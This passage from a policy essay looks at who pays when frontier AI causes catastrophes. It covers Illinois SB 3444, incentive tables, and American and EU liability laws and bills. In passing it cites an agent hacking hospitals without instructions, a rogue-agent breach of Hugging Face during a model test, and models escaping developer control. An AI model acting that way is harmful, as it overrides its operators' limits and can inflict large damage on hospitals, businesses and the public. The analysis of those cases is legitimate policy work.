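A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model's test results. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for risks, what results would worry it, and what it would do about them. But the bill did not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could publish a weak protocol, follow it and keep its immunity.

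The publishing conditions also would not apply to a model that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer that had produced a similar protocol could instead sign up to the European Union's code for general-purpose AI or agree to let a federal agency test its models. A developer could also follow another state's similar framework, so it might have gained immunity in Illinois by obeying California's transparency law, which offers no such immunity in California.

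The shield would probably not cover the worm that disabled hospitals and ports, although it did $200 billion of damage, because it was not one of the listed weapons and a human criminal had requested and released it. The developer could try to argue that the model had aided a crime by itself. An agent that broke into hospitals without instructions, or a model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen, would fit the definition much better.

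OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It testified instead for SB 3261, which would require independent audits of developers' safety plans and reports of serious incidents to the state's attorney general (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*).

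Weil told Munis that SB 3444 gave developers near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the exception for intentional or reckless conduct, because victims would find intent very hard to prove. She added that fault typically doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous. This is strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, though they have not yet applied it to AI. But the shield would be a large change from negligence too, because victims would have to prove at least recklessness to win any damages. Today, they have to show roughly that much only to win punitive damages.

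SB 3444 did not pass. It missed a series of deadlines and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks on safety standards and risks (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). It also requires an outside audit every year, which no other state had required. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

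SB 3444 might not have protected developers much by itself. Illinois has about 4% of the American population, and courts elsewhere would often have applied their own state's law to claims by their residents. The bill mattered more as a model for other legislatures. OpenAI told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

### What a developer would still have to lose

The next table shows which safety programme the developer in the earlier example would buy if a shield like this one applied everywhere and covered every kind of catastrophe. That developer is worth $50 billion and would lose only $0.3 billion of business after harming strangers, and its victims either win everything it has left or get nothing. Its choice depends on the victims' chance of winning and on what it has to do to earn the shield. The table assumes that a court would find a developer with no programme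 reckless.

| Condition for the shield | Victims have a 50% chance | 65% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield available | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| Publish a protocol and avoid recklessness | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Adopt the advanced programme | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| Adopt the comprehensive programme | Advanced | Comprehensive | Comprehensive |

A liability shield in return for publishing a protocol makes the developer less careful in every column of the table. With the shield, the developer buys the basic programme only to avoid looking reckless, and would buy none if a court didn't consider that reckless.

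A shield with a strict condition can lead a developer to invest more in safety than ordinary liability would. When victims have a 65% chance of winning in court, the developer pays for the comprehensive programme to earn the shield. Without the shield, it would buy only the advanced one. At 50%, the risk of losing a lawsuit is too low to justify the extra expense, so the developer buys the advanced programme and accepts the risk of being sued. The condition starts to work when the victims' chance reaches about 60%. Lawmakers who want to exchange immunity for safety therefore need strong liability first, or developers have little reason to accept. When a developer does earn the shield, its victims receive no compensation.

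The $1 billion threshold also means that a developer could owe less for a larger disaster, which the law should not allow. If an agent were on course to do $1.1 billion of damage, stopping it at $900 million would save the public $200 million, but the developer would lose the shield and could owe $900 million. Most developers would stop it anyway, to protect their reputation and because letting it continue would be reckless. The American cap on nuclear liability doesn't create this incentive, since the owners owe more as the damage grows, up to the cap.

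### Rules before release

If damages are too weak, the government can instead require precautions before anyone is hurt. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four conditions for choosing between the two.

One condition is whether companies or regulators know more about the risks and precautions. When companies know more, liability has the advantage, because each company can choose its own precautions. AI developers usually know their own models best, so this condition favours liability. But liability can discourage them from testing for dangers. A law can require the tests, and a regulator that sees incident reports from every developer may notice something that no single company could.

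Regulation also has the advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the harm, because it doesn't depend on what they have left after a disaster. This favours regulation for small developers and for the very worst catastrophes. This advantage matters less for the largest companies when the harm is below a few hundred billion dollars.

Regulation is also better when companies would often escape a lawsuit. In AI this could happen because nobody can trace the model a criminal used, or because the victims suffered pure economic loss. Shavell's remaining condition, the cost of running each system, usually favours liability, especially for rare accidents. Courts cost money mainly when someone has been hurt, but an agency has to inspect safe companies as well.

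With so few developers at the frontier, though, inspection need not be expensive compared with the risk. An agency that spent $100 million a year on five developers would spend $200 million on each over ten years. If that moved a developer from the basic programme to the comprehensive one, the total social cost would fall from $2.01 billion to $0.6 billion, including the agency's cost.

A fine for missing a precaution has a big advantage over damages because it doesn't have to be as large as the disaster. The developer worth $5 billion gains $145 million by stopping at the basic programme. If inspectors always noticed, a fine of slightly more than $145 million would change its decision, and the developer could easily pay it. If they noticed only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $290 million.

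The regulator would have to know that the comprehensive programme was the right one. Suppose it is confident enough to require only the advanced programme. The table compares the choices of a small and a large developer, assuming that inspectors catch every violation, customers don't react, and any liability is strict.

| Rule | $5 billion at stake | $50 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Basic | Comprehensive |
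| Advanced programme required, compliance is a full defence | Advanced | Advanced |
| Advanced programme required, liability remains | Advanced | Comprehensive |

Combining the two is best because the requirement makes the small developer more careful, while the threat of damages keeps the large one from stopping at the legal minimum. Shavell reached the same general conclusion and argued that complying with regulations should not excuse a company from liability. If it did, no company would have a financial reason to do more than the regulations required.

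Regulation has political risks that Shavell's conditions don't cover. Reason reported that Ball called one bill's requirement for federal approval "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". An administration could use such a power against companies it disliked, or fail to use it against companies it favoured. Even without a general AI law, the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Courts are slower than regulators, but private parties can sue without political approval.

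### How the main laws and bills treat private lawsuits

The table below shows the legal position in early December 2026. It uses "private lawsuit" to mean a claim for damages by someone the AI system has harmed.

| Law or proposal | Status | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Left them to existing law; the attorney general would have enforced its safety duties |
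| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Creates no new claim for victims |
| California SB 813 | Proposed in 2025 | Early versions protected developers that a private body had certified |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Creates no new claim for victims |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled in May 2026 | Would have removed most claims for listed catastrophes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Indirect, as published plans and audits may help to show whether a developer was careful |
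| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in Congress in 2025 | Would let victims bring federal product liability claims |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Released in March 2026 | Would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Would make developers liable for some hacking by agents |
| Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act | Draft released in October 2026 | Would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers |
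| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared with lawmakers by October 2026 | Mainly a system of testing, disclosure and court-ordered halts |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Lets individuals recover for defective software without proving fault |

### State laws

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than the state laws that followed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, which included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. It would also have barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under the bill to users. Courts could have disregarded corporate structures designed to avoid that liability, making it harder for a company to protect itself by placing risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting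 that it regulated models by their size and cost even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That may be enough to make a company publish a framework, but it is far below the fine of over $145 million needed in the example. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be closer to SB 53, also relies on the state for enforcement.

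These laws can still help victims in court, because if a company breaks a promise in its published framework, a jury may treat that as evidence of carelessness. But victims would have to show that the lapse caused their injuries, and a failure to publish a report, for example, would rarely cause a computer worm.

Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It would help a company hacked by an agent, because the developer could not avoid liability merely by blaming the agent, but the company would still have to prove negligence. The law matters less in the worm case, since the developer would blame the criminal instead.

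Early versions of SB 813 would have had the state license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would have protected a developer in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This is a stronger exchange of legal protection for precautions than SB 3444's, because someone other than the developer has to approve the precautions. Its value depends on how strict the certifiers are, and they have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose and pay them.

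### The European rules

The European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI systems, as a product. People can recover for death, injury, damaged property and lost data caused by a defect, whether or not they bought the product. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the developer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

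These rules solve some of the problems that American victims face, but most of the $200 billion would probably fall outside them, because only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work. Patients injured when a hospital's computers failed might recover damages from the developer if they could show that the model was defective. The hospital could not claim for its computers under the directive, nor could a company claim for goods stuck in a port.

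The directive also excludes non-commercial free and open-source software, and software that a company has not yet put on the market or into service. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a developer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence protects developers in the cases Weil uses to argue for strict liability, where nobody could have predicted a model's behaviour.

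### New claims in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a bill by senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Foreign developers could not deploy their systems in the United States unless they appointed someone there to receive lawsuits, according to the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This would make it easier to sue a foreign company, though not necessarily to collect the money. The Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed, even if the harm had already happened. That could help existing victims, but it can't change how careful developers were with past releases.

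Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is broader. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that developers would face strict liability as well as negligence claims, for harms that include financial loss. Covering financial loss might help the companies whose goods were stuck in port. Victims would not have to identify a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", a rule that resembles the argument that a release can itself be careless. If a developer and a company using its system both contributed to the harm, victims could recover full damages from either. The draft would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which would weaken Ball's preferred method even between companies that had negotiated freely.

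The breach of Hugging Face led to narrower proposals. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced AI, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026). They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Hawley also rejected any exemption from competition law for AI companies, such as the one Friedman proposes.

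Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to use reasonable safeguards. Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies could go to prison. The threat of prison can deter executives even when their company could not pay damages, but prosecutors would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The civil part depends on what counts as a reasonable safeguard, so it would have many of the same problems as negligence.

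On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks the same day (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Trahan's draft is meant to help the people whom market discipline protects least. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the draft and the Hawley and Murphy bill as responses to hacking by AI agents. A company in Hugging Face's position would be an obvious claimant, but people harmed by a pathogen that a terrorist had designed with a chatbot's help would probably have to rely on existing law.

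### Federal rules and the lawsuits they might displace

Congress could also limit liability without passing an explicit shield. Federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), and most tort law is state law. A federal safety standard could therefore block some lawsuits even if Congress did not intend it to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal airbag rule barred a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, even though the underlying statute included a clause preserving common-law liability.

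The House's main frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws specifically about developing AI models for a period of three years, but preserved laws of general applicability. Those general laws should include ordinary negligence law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

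In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that obeying federal rules should not give a developer immunity or even a presumption against liability. It also wanted Congress to preserve common-law claims except where federal law took over specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks. If federal law governed testing, a developer might still argue that victims could no longer sue it for careless testing, although the proposed rule against immunity would weaken that argument.

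News emerged in October that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

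Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the draft for leaving out smaller disasters and other harms, such as fraud, and for potentially overriding stronger state laws. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The high threshold would matter less if people could still sue for damages over harms below it. Baker Botts says the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and does not list tort law among them. Whether such suits survived would depend largely on the final wording, because a court might have to apply reasoning like that in *Geier*.

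The word "imminent" could also exclude serious risks. A model with a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster over ten years is extremely dangerous, but a judge might decide that the disaster was not imminent because it would probably never happen. Damages can still discourage such a release because they don't depend on persuading a judge in advance.

Senate leaders were discussing a different bill in September. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that it would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of those risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors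 to test products. Victims would benefit from a federal duty of care only if they could rely on it in court. If only the commerce secretary could enforce the duty, and it also displaced state negligence law, victims would be worse off than before.

Rules about releases can also miss harm from internal use. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have applied.

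Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan then began revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A business leaders' group called for AI liability rules the same month. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) notes that there was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December. President Trump had suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, and the new majorities were too small to override a veto without Republican votes. For now, most Americans harmed by someone else's AI system will have to rely on state tort law.
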